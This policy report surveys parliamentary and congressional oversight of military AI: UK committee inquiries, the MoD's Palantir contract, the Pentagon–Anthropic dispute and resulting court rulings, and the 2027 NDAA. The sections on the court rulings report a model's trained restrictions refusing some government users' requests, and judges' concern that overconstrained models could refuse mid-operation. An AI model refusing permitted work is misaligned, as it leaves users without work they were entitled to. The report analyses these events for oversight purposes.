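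| Keep human control at every stage, from design to use | Agreed, with the degree of control depending on context | Rules on dependable AI, November 2024 |
| Publish the ethics panel's papers and widen its remit | Agreed to publish, and called the remit wide enough already | Four more meetings by October 2025 |
| Let an independent committee overhaul AI procurement | Would consider outside expertise | Palantir, a supplier, led a review of software buying |
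| Give Parliament time and information to examine AI policy | Agreed in general terms | Lords debate in April 2024 |

The ministry's refusal to define autonomous weapons has the widest consequences. The committee's definition of a fully autonomous weapon was close to the usual one, which depends on what a weapon can do once activated. The ministry objected that campaigners would treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban, and that a definition based on a weapon's potential would include systems whose autonomous functions the armed forces had disabled. The second objection raises a real drafting problem, but a definition could deal with it by covering only the functions in use. The fear of a ban is a diplomatic concern and does little to explain why Parliament should go without a working definition. If a member asks how many autonomous weapons the forces own, the ministry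 can reply that it has no agreed way to count them.

The ministry had a better case for not giving a total for AI spending, because AI is usually one component of a larger system. Officials compared separating out its cost to pricing the AI in a smartphone. But the ministry also buys software through separate contracts, and it could have offered a yearly list of those contracts as a partial account.

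The committee was particularly concerned about how weapons reviews would handle systems that continue learning after deployment. The ministry agreed that existing procedures would have to adapt and said that another review "would be appropriate" if an update materially changed a weapon. The ministry itself decides what counts as material. It promised to remain transparent with Parliament but offered no regular report on its reviews.

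### The rules on dependable AI

In its reply the ministry also promised detailed internal rules for early 2024. It published them in November 2024, after a change of government, as Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The rules apply to every defence project that includes AI. Each part of the ministry must name a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who submits a yearly statement, backed by auditable evidence, on whether the organisation follows the policy. Seventeen organisations have named one, including the Army, the nuclear weapons establishment and the Oil and Pipeline Agency.

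These officers check that procedures exist but do not test or certify systems. Project teams manage most risks themselves. Novel, risky or contentious uses may need approval from very senior officials or a minister.

In October 2025 the Ministry of Defence published a summary of the first statements. The ministry said the work was at a "formative stage" and named the shortage of qualified people as the biggest problem in every statement. It also admitted that contract terms were inconsistent and that some organisations could not yet judge what suppliers offered them. These admissions give a select committee specific problems to pursue, but the summary omits how many AI systems the forces use, which of them failed a check, and whether anyone stopped a project. The ministry also promised to act on the report's recommendations but did not list any.

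The Lords committee deserves only part of the credit for these rules. The ministry was about to publish them when it replied to the committee, and they put into practice principles it had adopted in 2022. The inquiry did lead the ministry to commit publicly to a publication date, which it missed by several months.

### The Commons committee asks for more speed

A sub-committee of the Commons Defence Committee began its own inquiry in December 2023. It received 22 submissions and questioned academics, officials and companies, including Palantir and Anduril, before the 2024 election interrupted its work. The full committee took over the evidence and published *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* in January 2025. The sub-committee had not invited evidence on safety, accountability or lethal force because it did not want to repeat the Lords inquiry.

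The committee's other points were mostly about industry and pace. It found a gap between the ministry's rhetoric and reality, and said officials too often treated AI as a novelty. It wanted the head of the armed forces to lead the change, clearer information for small companies about what the ministry would buy, and more willingness to take calculated risks. It also noted that the new rules on dependable AI gave detailed guidance on managing risk but little on pace.

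Emma Lewell-Buck, a Labour member of the committee, presented the report to the Commons on 13 January, according to *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence* (2025) in Hansard, the official record of debates. Julian Lewis, a Conservative member, asked whether the ministry had people who could assess proposals for new weapons. She replied that the sub-committee had not found it easy to get all the information it wanted, and that members still had no clear picture of what the ministry was doing with AI. The government's reply, *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (House of Commons Defence Committee, 2025), appeared on 4 April 2025.

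One chamber thus urged the ministry to be cautious, while the other urged it to move quickly. The ministry can do both, for example by buying quickly and still publishing test results. But neither committee worked out which checks the ministry should keep when it buys faster.

### Which steps faster buying shortens

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), examines that problem. It divides a typical purchase into six steps and describes how Ukraine, the United States and the United Kingdom have tried to buy faster. It covers checks inside government and has little on parliaments, so the right-hand column below is an inference about what each step can offer members of parliament.

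| Step | How faster buying changes it | What the step can offer a parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the military need | Suppliers show what they have, and the forces look for a use | A chance to ask whether the forces need the system |
| Setting technical requirements | The ministry accepts a basic version and improves it in service | A written standard, such as an error rate |
| Inviting bids | A direct award or a simpler procedure replaces a full competition | Rival prices, and complaints from losing firms |
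| Evaluation and selection | More testing happens after delivery or is left to suppliers | Results before the ministry commits itself |
| Contract and delivery | Frequent updates replace a single delivery | A fixed product for auditors to compare with the order |
| Review | Review merges into continuous updating | A finished programme to inquire into |

Ukraine has gone furthest, letting military units buy directly from Brave1, an online marketplace with more than 1,000 products, including autonomous drones. Products reportedly pass a legal and ethical review first, but few details are public. In the United States, the Replicator initiative of 2023 aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, using a form of agreement that avoids the usual federal purchasing rules. The Pentagon said its policy on autonomous weapons still applied, but Goussac and Boulanin found no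 clear account of how officials would carry out the policy's reviews in so little time.

British changes are more modest. Under the Integrated Procurement Model of February 2024, equipment programmes should take at most five years and digital ones three. The ministry wants a basic usable version early and then improves it in stages. Goussac and Boulanin note that the procurement model brings in expert advice at the start of a programme but does not specify how the ministry's commitments on responsible AI enter the process. In November 2025 the ministry also began a pilot, the AI Model Arena, to test AI models against its own benchmarks. The results would be useful to a committee if the ministry shared them.

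The ministry's argument for speed is serious. Development of the F-35 fighter began in the mid-1990s and the first deliveries came in 2011, while AI companies develop products in weeks or months. In Ukraine, an advantage from AI can disappear within months as the other side adapts, so an army that waits for a complete specification may receive software that no longer works against its enemy. The government's 2025 defence review promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027 that would cut the time between detecting a target and striking it from hours to minutes. The Commons committee largely agreed with the ministry's argument, and one of its witnesses, Simona Soare of Lancaster University, argued that excessive caution also reduces military capability.

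The Lords committee recommended that the government set clear criteria for each system in advance and keep checking whether it meets them after deployment, with regular independent audits. Goussac and Boulanin also reject a simple choice between speed and responsibility. They want accountability at each decision point and a state that can test suppliers' claims itself. This approach is sensible for software that changes often, but it requires qualified staff, which the ministry's own report found lacking. In an earlier essay for SIPRI, Goussac warned that leaving purchases to individual units could mean that nobody with knowledge of AI reviews them.

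### The Palantir agreement

Parliament has even fewer steps to examine when the ministry renews software that the forces already use. A Conservative government signed a three-year enterprise agreement with Palantir in 2022 for licences and support across the ministry. In September 2025 a Labour government announced a strategic partnership with the company, which was to invest up to £1.5 billion in the UK and create up to 350 jobs, according to the UK government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*. The partnership was non-binding and committed the ministry to no spending. But members learned five months later, from a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence* (2026), that the briefing for the Defence Secretary's September meeting with Palantir had mentioned the contract to come.

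The Ministry of Defence announced the contract in *UK5* (2025), a notice published on the government's tender website on 17 December 2025. The contract costs £240.6 million for three years from April 2026 and covers software described as supporting "live operational decision making". The ministry said it would not hold a competition because only Palantir could license and fully support the existing system, and a new supplier would have to rebuild it, obtain security approval again and retrain staff.

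The Ministry of Defence made the award decision the same day and began a standstill of eight working days, during which competitors can challenge an award. It signed the contract on 30 December, the day the standstill ended, so members had those days over Christmas to react.

Parliament questioned the contract on 10 February 2026, six weeks after it was signed. According to Hansard's *Ministry of Defence* (2026), James Cartlidge, the Conservative defence spokesman, obtained an urgent question. He had been procurement minister when the ministry introduced its faster purchasing model. He asked the question because of a scandal about Peter Mandelson, the sacked ambassador to Washington, whose consultancy, Global Counsel, had Palantir as a client.

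Luke Pollard, the minister who replied, told members that Mandelson had no influence and that the Defence Secretary alone had made the decision. Tanmanjeet Singh Dhesi, who chairs the Defence Committee, asked why the ministry had not held a competition. Pollard answered that the law allowed a direct award and that the ministry had followed the procedures. He said that the data stay in the UK under the ministry's control and that Palantir can change nothing without the ministry's consent. When two members asked for an exit strategy, Pollard replied that the ministry reviews all its contracts and wants more British suppliers, but he did not give a plan for replacing this contract.

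Written questions produced a few more facts. Parallel Parliament's *Palantir* (2026) includes two answers from 24 February. One stated that the cost fell within existing budgets and needed no separate Treasury approval, while the other listed the Treasury among the departments in the approval process. Both can be true if the Treasury examined the deal without having to release extra money, but a member would have had to ask again to find out. When a member asked whether Mandelson or his firm had advised on the contract, the ministry only referred the member to public databases of contracts.

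Members could not easily obtain the contract itself. The Ministry of Defence's notice of 23 January, *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026), offered a redacted copy "upon request" after 90 days. *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract* (Amin, 2026) points out that the law requires departments to publish such contracts online within 90 days or state publicly why they are withholding them. The ministry had done neither and blamed an administrative error. The deadline had passed at the end of March, more than seven months before the article.

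The January notice does list quarterly measures of Palantir's performance, covering the platform's availability, response times to faults, the needs of individual programmes, and social commitments such as creating jobs. None mentions accuracy. The ministry may have set accuracy standards for individual programmes, but a member cannot tell from the notice whether it has.

Journalists found out more than members did about the ministry's wider relationship with Palantir. Amin and Geoghegan (2026), in *Revealed*, used freedom of information requests to show that the company had led an undisclosed review of how the ministry buys software. Palantir's UK head presented the review to Pollard in February, the month of the urgent question. It recommended less paperwork, lighter scrutiny of new deals and the expansion of existing contracts without fresh competition. The ministry rejected only one of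 the review's 35 recommendations outright. The Lords committee had asked for independent executives to overhaul AI procurement, but this advice on the rules came from a company with a direct interest in the result.

### What changed because a committee asked

No public evidence suggests that Parliament's questions changed the price, supplier or terms of the Palantir agreement. They did put the ministry's reasons and its assurances about data on record, which members can use to challenge it later. The humble address that the Commons passed in February 2026 was a stronger tool, because it ordered the government to produce papers about Mandelson. Pollard promised to honour it for defence documents too, with Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee involved in deciding what the government could safely release. In June a member asked whether the ministry had sent that committee its correspondence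 with Palantir and Global Counsel. The ministry referred the member to a statement from April (UK Parliament, 2026).

The Lords inquiry had more effect, mostly on transparency. The ministry conceded that it had "more to do" on its ethics panel and promised to publish the panel's membership, terms of reference and minutes, although it said that work on this had already begun. The inquiry also made the government explain why it refuses to define autonomous weapons, but did not change policy on any point the ministry resisted. Officials may also take more care when they expect a committee's questions, but that can't be measured from the public record.

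Part of the weakness is that nobody was responsible for following up. The Lords appoint committees of this kind for a single inquiry, and this one no longer existed after it reported. Its chair, Lord Lisvane, opened a debate on the report in April 2024 (Hansard, 2024), but the committee could not summon officials again when the rules on dependable AI came out. The Commons Defence Committee could have summoned them, but it had left weapons and ethics out of its own inquiry.

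In June 2026 another Commons committee, on science and technology, called Palantir's growing role in the public sector an "unacceptable point of weakness", according to UK Parliament's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026). It urged the government to use a break clause in Palantir's health service contract in 2027 and to adopt a strategy to avoid dependence on single suppliers. The defence agreement runs until March 2029. Unless the ministry prepares an alternative before then, it will be able to again justify a direct award by saying that only Palantir can support its existing system.

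## The Pentagon and Anthropic: usage limits set by contract

British members of Parliament struggled to obtain the terms on which Palantir supplies their armed forces. In the United States, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fought publicly with Anthropic over supply terms in 2026. The department wanted to use Anthropic's AI model Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two limits. Congress took no part in the negotiations, and most of the public evidence about them comes from two lawsuits that Anthropic brought after the talks failed.

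### The contracts of July 2025

By July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years and covered integrating AI across the department, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling largely in Anthropic's favour.

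Anthropic described its agreement as a prototype "other transaction", which lets the Pentagon avoid most federal purchasing rules. Under 10 U.S.C. 4022, the Pentagon had to give the defence committees advance notice of such agreements only above $500 million. The four agreements had a combined ceiling of $800 million, but each fell below the threshold. Members of Congress could learn the companies' names and the ceiling from a press release, but nothing required the Pentagon to show them the usage limits.

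Anthropic's limits predated the agreement. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had a version for national security work, Claude Gov, which they reached through partner companies' platforms. Those partners accepted a usage policy looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 the policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

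Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these limits. The limits did not worry the Pentagon at first. While they were in force, its security agency cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after vetting the company for 18 months.

### From negotiation to blacklist

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage limits and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language by email.

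On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Pentagon's negotiating position general policy by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into all of the department's contracts for AI services. Congress did not vote on the order.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to the military and the other treated its product as essential.

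Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies that needed time to replace it. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. He signed the formal determinations under two statutes on 3 March, and Anthropic received them the next day.

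Also on 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close here". No deal followed, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

### What each side said

In his announcement, Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He wrote that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide what the armed forces do.

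In a four-page memorandum of 2 March, Michael explained why the Pentagon had come to see a disagreement over terms as a security risk. He wrote that Anthropic wanted an approval role in military operations, and later explained that its leaders had told the Pentagon in December to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record connect this to the January raid in Venezuela. Michael concluded that Anthropic might disable its software during an operation.

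Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI changes what the government can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had proposed the limits because it knew how its models fail. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He also said that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation the executive had asked about.

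The Pentagon's strongest practical argument is the phone call, since a commander in combat cannot wait for a company to interpret its own contract. But the evidence for it is thin, because it comes from a declaration that Michael wrote after Anthropic had sued, and the California court found no sign that Anthropic wanted any control over operations beyond the two limits. A narrower worry is harder to dismiss. Phrases such as "mass surveillance" and "lethal autonomous warfare" leave room for disagreement, and the executive's question showed that a supplier might raise the matter during an operation.

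### Two supply-chain laws

Hegseth used two statutes that Congress wrote to keep compromised technology out of government systems. Each requires a written finding that exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Differences between the statutes decided the two cases.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
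| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| What it protects | National security systems | Covered information technology |
| Warning to the company | None in the statute | Notice and a chance to respond, which the agency may delay in an emergency |
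| Court that reviewed it | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, which has exclusive jurisdiction |
| Outcome in 2026 | Set aside on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |

An early analysis in Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, granted that Claude gave real reason to question the supplier's reliability, but concluded that Hegseth had gone beyond what the law allows.

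### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March. She ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, and no trial was needed because the two sides agreed on the main facts. Her ruling covered Trump's ban, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under section 3252. She rejected only one of Anthropic's main claims, that the president had exceeded his own powers.

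The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar companies with military contracts from doing any business with Anthropic.

On the designation, Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, and that a company that openly insists on a contract term is not an adversary trying to subvert a system. The Pentagon first claimed that Anthropic might interfere with a model during an operation. It no longer defended that claim in court, because Anthropic showed that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The Pentagon also tests each new version before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect, so its only reason specific to Anthropic was that it did not trust the company.

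Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She concluded that it had also denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She relied partly on Michael's memorandum, which said that the risk rose when Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also noted that the government went on to discuss work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos. Those discussions are hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

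Her ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic, and she stressed that the department may choose its own suppliers.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under section 4713. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

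On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority opinion, written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao, starts from the fact that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Unlike the usage policy, which Anthropic could not enforce, these trained restrictions can make the model refuse a request without anyone at the company knowing. The California court had examined one such case, in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic helped to fix the problem, and Lin found no evidence that the agency was dissatisfied.

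The majority read "manipulate" in the statute to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, without requiring a bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the test as "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". (CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.) On this reading, a company that builds limits into its product, and might add more, creates a risk that the product will deny its user some function.

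Katsas accepted that Anthropic has no switch for turning off an installed model, but argued that the Pentagon will need new versions and that Anthropic shapes each of them through training. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the passage describing the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

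Lin had partly answered this by pointing out that the Pentagon tests new versions and decides when to install them. But testing is more likely to reveal refusals that testers anticipate than ones that depend on an unusual combat situation. The majority's concern is therefore reasonable on engineering grounds, but it applies to every lab that trains its models to refuse some requests, and all the leading labs do.

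Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" in the statute takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", so the law covers deliberate and deceptive subversion. In her view, Congress did not mean it to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label. The wording gives her some support, because the list consists almost entirely of hostile acts, but "any person" is plainly wider than the "adversary" of the older law. Kevin Frazier agrees with her in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own statements point to a different kind of threat.

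### Did the Pentagon punish speech or a refusal?

The two rulings are compatible on the statutes. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. They disagree on free speech, although both consider the same events. Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that it did not cause the designation. The passage of his opinion printed in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) relies on timing. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in July 2025. Negotiations continued after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic rejected the clause.

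To Lin, the timing suggested instead that the government objected to the publicity more than to the terms. Anthropic had held the same contractual position for two years without trouble, and nobody mentioned a supply-chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute. Private talks also continued after the government publicly punished the company.

The timing doesn't show whether the Pentagon was reacting to Anthropic's formal refusal or to its public criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both. Michael's memorandum is better evidence. It lists the refusal and the hostile press coverage as separate reasons, so the coverage seems to have played some part. It is much less clear that the Pentagon would have held back if Anthropic had refused without public criticism.

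Henderson did not reach the free-speech question, since she thought the statute gave Hegseth no power to act in the first place.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Samuel Morse expects the court to grant the petition because since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases. The government's appeal against Lin's March provisional order had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The section 4713 designation stands for now, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it.

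### What Congress learned, and when

Section 3252 requires the Secretary to send the responsible congressional committees a notice that discusses which less intrusive measures the department considered and why they would not work. Lin described this duty as a way to preserve the Secretary's reasoning for congressional oversight.

Hegseth wrote in six identical letters that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, without naming any. One obvious option was to end the contract and buy from someone else, which Anthropic had offered to help with. The government argued in court that this would not have kept Claude out of subcontractors' work, but Michael had not included that argument in his memorandum. Lin held that the letters violated the statute.

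Congress had written the reporting duty for its own benefit, but the duty took effect only because Anthropic, which estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, went to court. The lawsuit also made public the emails and Michael's memorandum, from which members of Congress learned far more than they had from the notices. A smaller supplier might have accepted the clause or left quietly, and Congress would have learned little in either case.

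The D.C. Circuit required less consideration of alternatives under the 2018 law. It accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining each contractor's possible uses of Claude. If that reasoning stands, a future secretary can satisfy the judges with a short explanation, and committees that want a longer one will have to press for it themselves.

Two Democratic senators responded publicly in March 2026. Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth to question the designation, and Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would write limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance into law. Neither step undid the designation. A letter from one senator does not oblige the Pentagon to hand over a contract, and Slotkin's bill, like a committee subpoena, needs support from the majority.

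### What "any lawful use" allows

An "any lawful use" clause adds no limits beyond those already in law, so its practical meaning depends on what Congress has prohibited. Congress has left a good deal unrestricted on the two subjects that Anthropic cared about.

No federal statute requires a human to approve each strike by an autonomous weapon. The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, which calls for appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force and for senior officials to review certain weapons before development and fielding. The defense secretary can revise the directive without Congress. The law of armed conflict also applies, but it does not expressly require a person to make the decision to strike.

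More law governs surveillance of Americans, including the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. But government agencies have bought location records and browsing data from commercial brokers without a warrant. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop such purchases by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

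AI makes this gap more important. Analysts could never review the movement records of millions of people, so the labour involved used to protect privacy even where the law did not. A language model can sort the records, link them to names and write a summary of each person.

The table compares a few uses under the Pentagon's clause and under Anthropic's terms as they stood in January 2026. The last three rows are inferences from the wording, and a court could read them differently.

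| Use of the model | "Any lawful use" | Anthropic's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing foreign intelligence | Allowed | Allowed |
| Offensive cyber operation abroad | Allowed if the operation is lawful | Allowed |
| Proposing targets to an officer who decides | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Choosing and attacking targets with no human decision | Allowed if it meets the law of war, with Pentagon policy as the main further check | Barred |
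| Profiling large numbers of Americans from purchased data | Probably allowed in part | Barred |

The dispute was narrow. Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in decision-support systems, including those that propose targets for an officer to approve, and armed forces are most likely to use a language model in combat today in such systems. Anthropic's limit would apply only if the officer were removed from the process, not if the officer approved every proposal in a few seconds.

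### What the other labs accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic and published part of the text. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI announced an added term against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would keep its own safety systems running in the deployment.

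Amodei dismissed these safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. He was a rival who had just lost a customer, but the published wording on weapons gives his view some support. The weapons limit in OpenAI's contract depends on department policy, so it relaxes if the Pentagon relaxes its directive. The surveillance term goes further because it bars a purpose rather than only repeating that the law applies. Its weak point is the word "intentional", since an analyst who collects data on foreigners and also picks up data on Americans could say that the latter was not the aim.

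Google and xAI also agreed to supply GenAI.mil. Hegseth's remark that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns suggests that these labs resisted less. The remark is weak evidence of what their contracts contain, though, because he was negotiating at the time. A group of OpenAI and Google employees disagreed with their employers and filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities.

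### Should suppliers set the limits?

The main argument against Anthropic concerns democratic accountability. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he argues that it may not expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters cannot remove a chief executive, and a company could loosen or tighten its limits for commercial reasons without asking anyone.

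This is a good argument against relying on suppliers for the long term, but a weaker defence of what the Pentagon did. A term the buyer knows and has accepted is a condition of sale, and the buyer can go elsewhere, as the Pentagon did. The word "veto" fits better where no other supplier exists or where replacing one takes years. Britain's Palantir contract looks more like that case. Claude was already used in classified work by February 2026, which is why even Trump's order allowed six months for the change.

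The democratic argument also sets a higher standard for the Pentagon than its supporters admit. If the people's representatives should decide how the military uses AI, a memorandum from an appointed secretary is a poor substitute for a statute. Hegseth answers to an elected president, which gives his order more legitimacy than a company's usage policy. But the order used procurement to settle a question about surveillance of Americans, on which Congress has legislated for decades.

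Anthropic's supporters can reply that its limits applied from 2024, while Congress had not acted, and that they came from people who knew how the models fail. Contract terms can also be more specific than a law and easier to revise when the models improve.

Contractual usage limits are still a poor substitute for law. Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon respected its limits, so a breach would probably have come to light only through a leak or an unhappy partner. The limits applied only to one company's customers, and they lasted only until the Pentagon objected, removed Anthropic as a supplier and kept its freedom of action. The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives other companies a strong reason not to propose similar terms. CCIA argues that the decision treats open licensing conditions as a security threat, and a firm that depends on defence revenue will not want to test whether the full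 court agrees.

Under Anthropic's terms, the company and its partners decided which uses were off limits, while the Pentagon's clause lets the department decide, within the law. Legislators voted on neither arrangement and had no routine way to learn which terms applied.

Because the clause refers to the law, a new statute can narrow what every contract containing it allows, which its critics tend to overlook. This holds whichever lab supplies the model and whether or not that lab agrees with the rule. A ban on profiling Americans from purchased data would apply to the Pentagon's use of Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT on the day it took effect, with no renegotiation. Congress can therefore impose by statute the limits that Anthropic could not secure in months of talks, and the Senate's defence bill for 2027 contains rules on autonomy that would start to do this.

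## The US defence bill for 2027: writing rules for military AI into law

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee drafted rules that would require human supervision of autonomous weapons and bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The rules are part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2027, the yearly law that sets US defence policy. As of early December the House and Senate had not yet published an agreed text, so it was unclear whether the final bill would include the rules.

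### Why military AI rules end up in the defence act

Each year the president sends Congress a budget request, which in 2026 arrived on 3 April. The armed services committees of the House and the Senate then draft separate versions of the act. Once the committees' leaders agree on a single text, both chambers vote on it and the president signs it. The act covers most defence activities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*, but a separate appropriation provides the money.

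Congress has passed the act 65 years in a row, according to Wilson (2025), in *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Members with smaller bills try to attach them to it, because a stand-alone bill on autonomous weapons would probably get no time on the Senate floor. Presidents also find the act hard to reject. When Trump vetoed the one for 2021, Congress overrode him. Members therefore also try to attach measures that have little to do with the armed forces. In 2026 some senators wanted to add an antitrust exemption for AI, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

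The drawback is that most members have little say over the details. The Senate committee usually drafts in private. For the 2026 act, the two chambers did not set up a formal conference committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. Instead, the leaders of the two armed services committees negotiated the text, as they had for three of the previous four acts, and released it on 8 December 2025 as an amendment to an unrelated bill. Trump signed it ten days later. Members had to accept or reject the whole text, so nobody could vote against one AI provision without also voting against the soldiers' pay rise.

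Congress had used earlier acts mainly to get information about autonomous weapons. The act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days when it changes its policy on such weapons. The act for 2025 requires yearly reports until 2029 on their approval and deployment, and the act for 2026 requires notice when officials waive the review the policy requires.

The 2026 act contains more on AI in general. It ordered the Pentagon to remove software from the Chinese company DeepSeek from its systems and to write security rules for the AI it uses and the contractors that supply it. It also ordered a common framework for assessing AI models, due in 2027, and a steering committee on the most advanced systems. The committee must report to Congress in January 2027. None of these provisions limits what a weapon may do without an operator.

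### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's limits on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 ordered another update by 3 September 2026, so some details of the 2023 version described here may no longer apply. Because of the notice rule in the 2024 act, the defence committees should know of any change even if the public does not.

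The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike, although news reports often describe it as keeping a human in the loop. In United Nations talks in 2018, the US government explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and depends on the weapon, the place and the kind of fighting. For example, an officer who switches on a ship's missile defences, knowing what they will shoot at, may have exercised enough judgement for them to fire without further approval for several minutes.

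The directive also requires that a weapon undergo realistic tests and that trained operators have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request further instructions from the operator.

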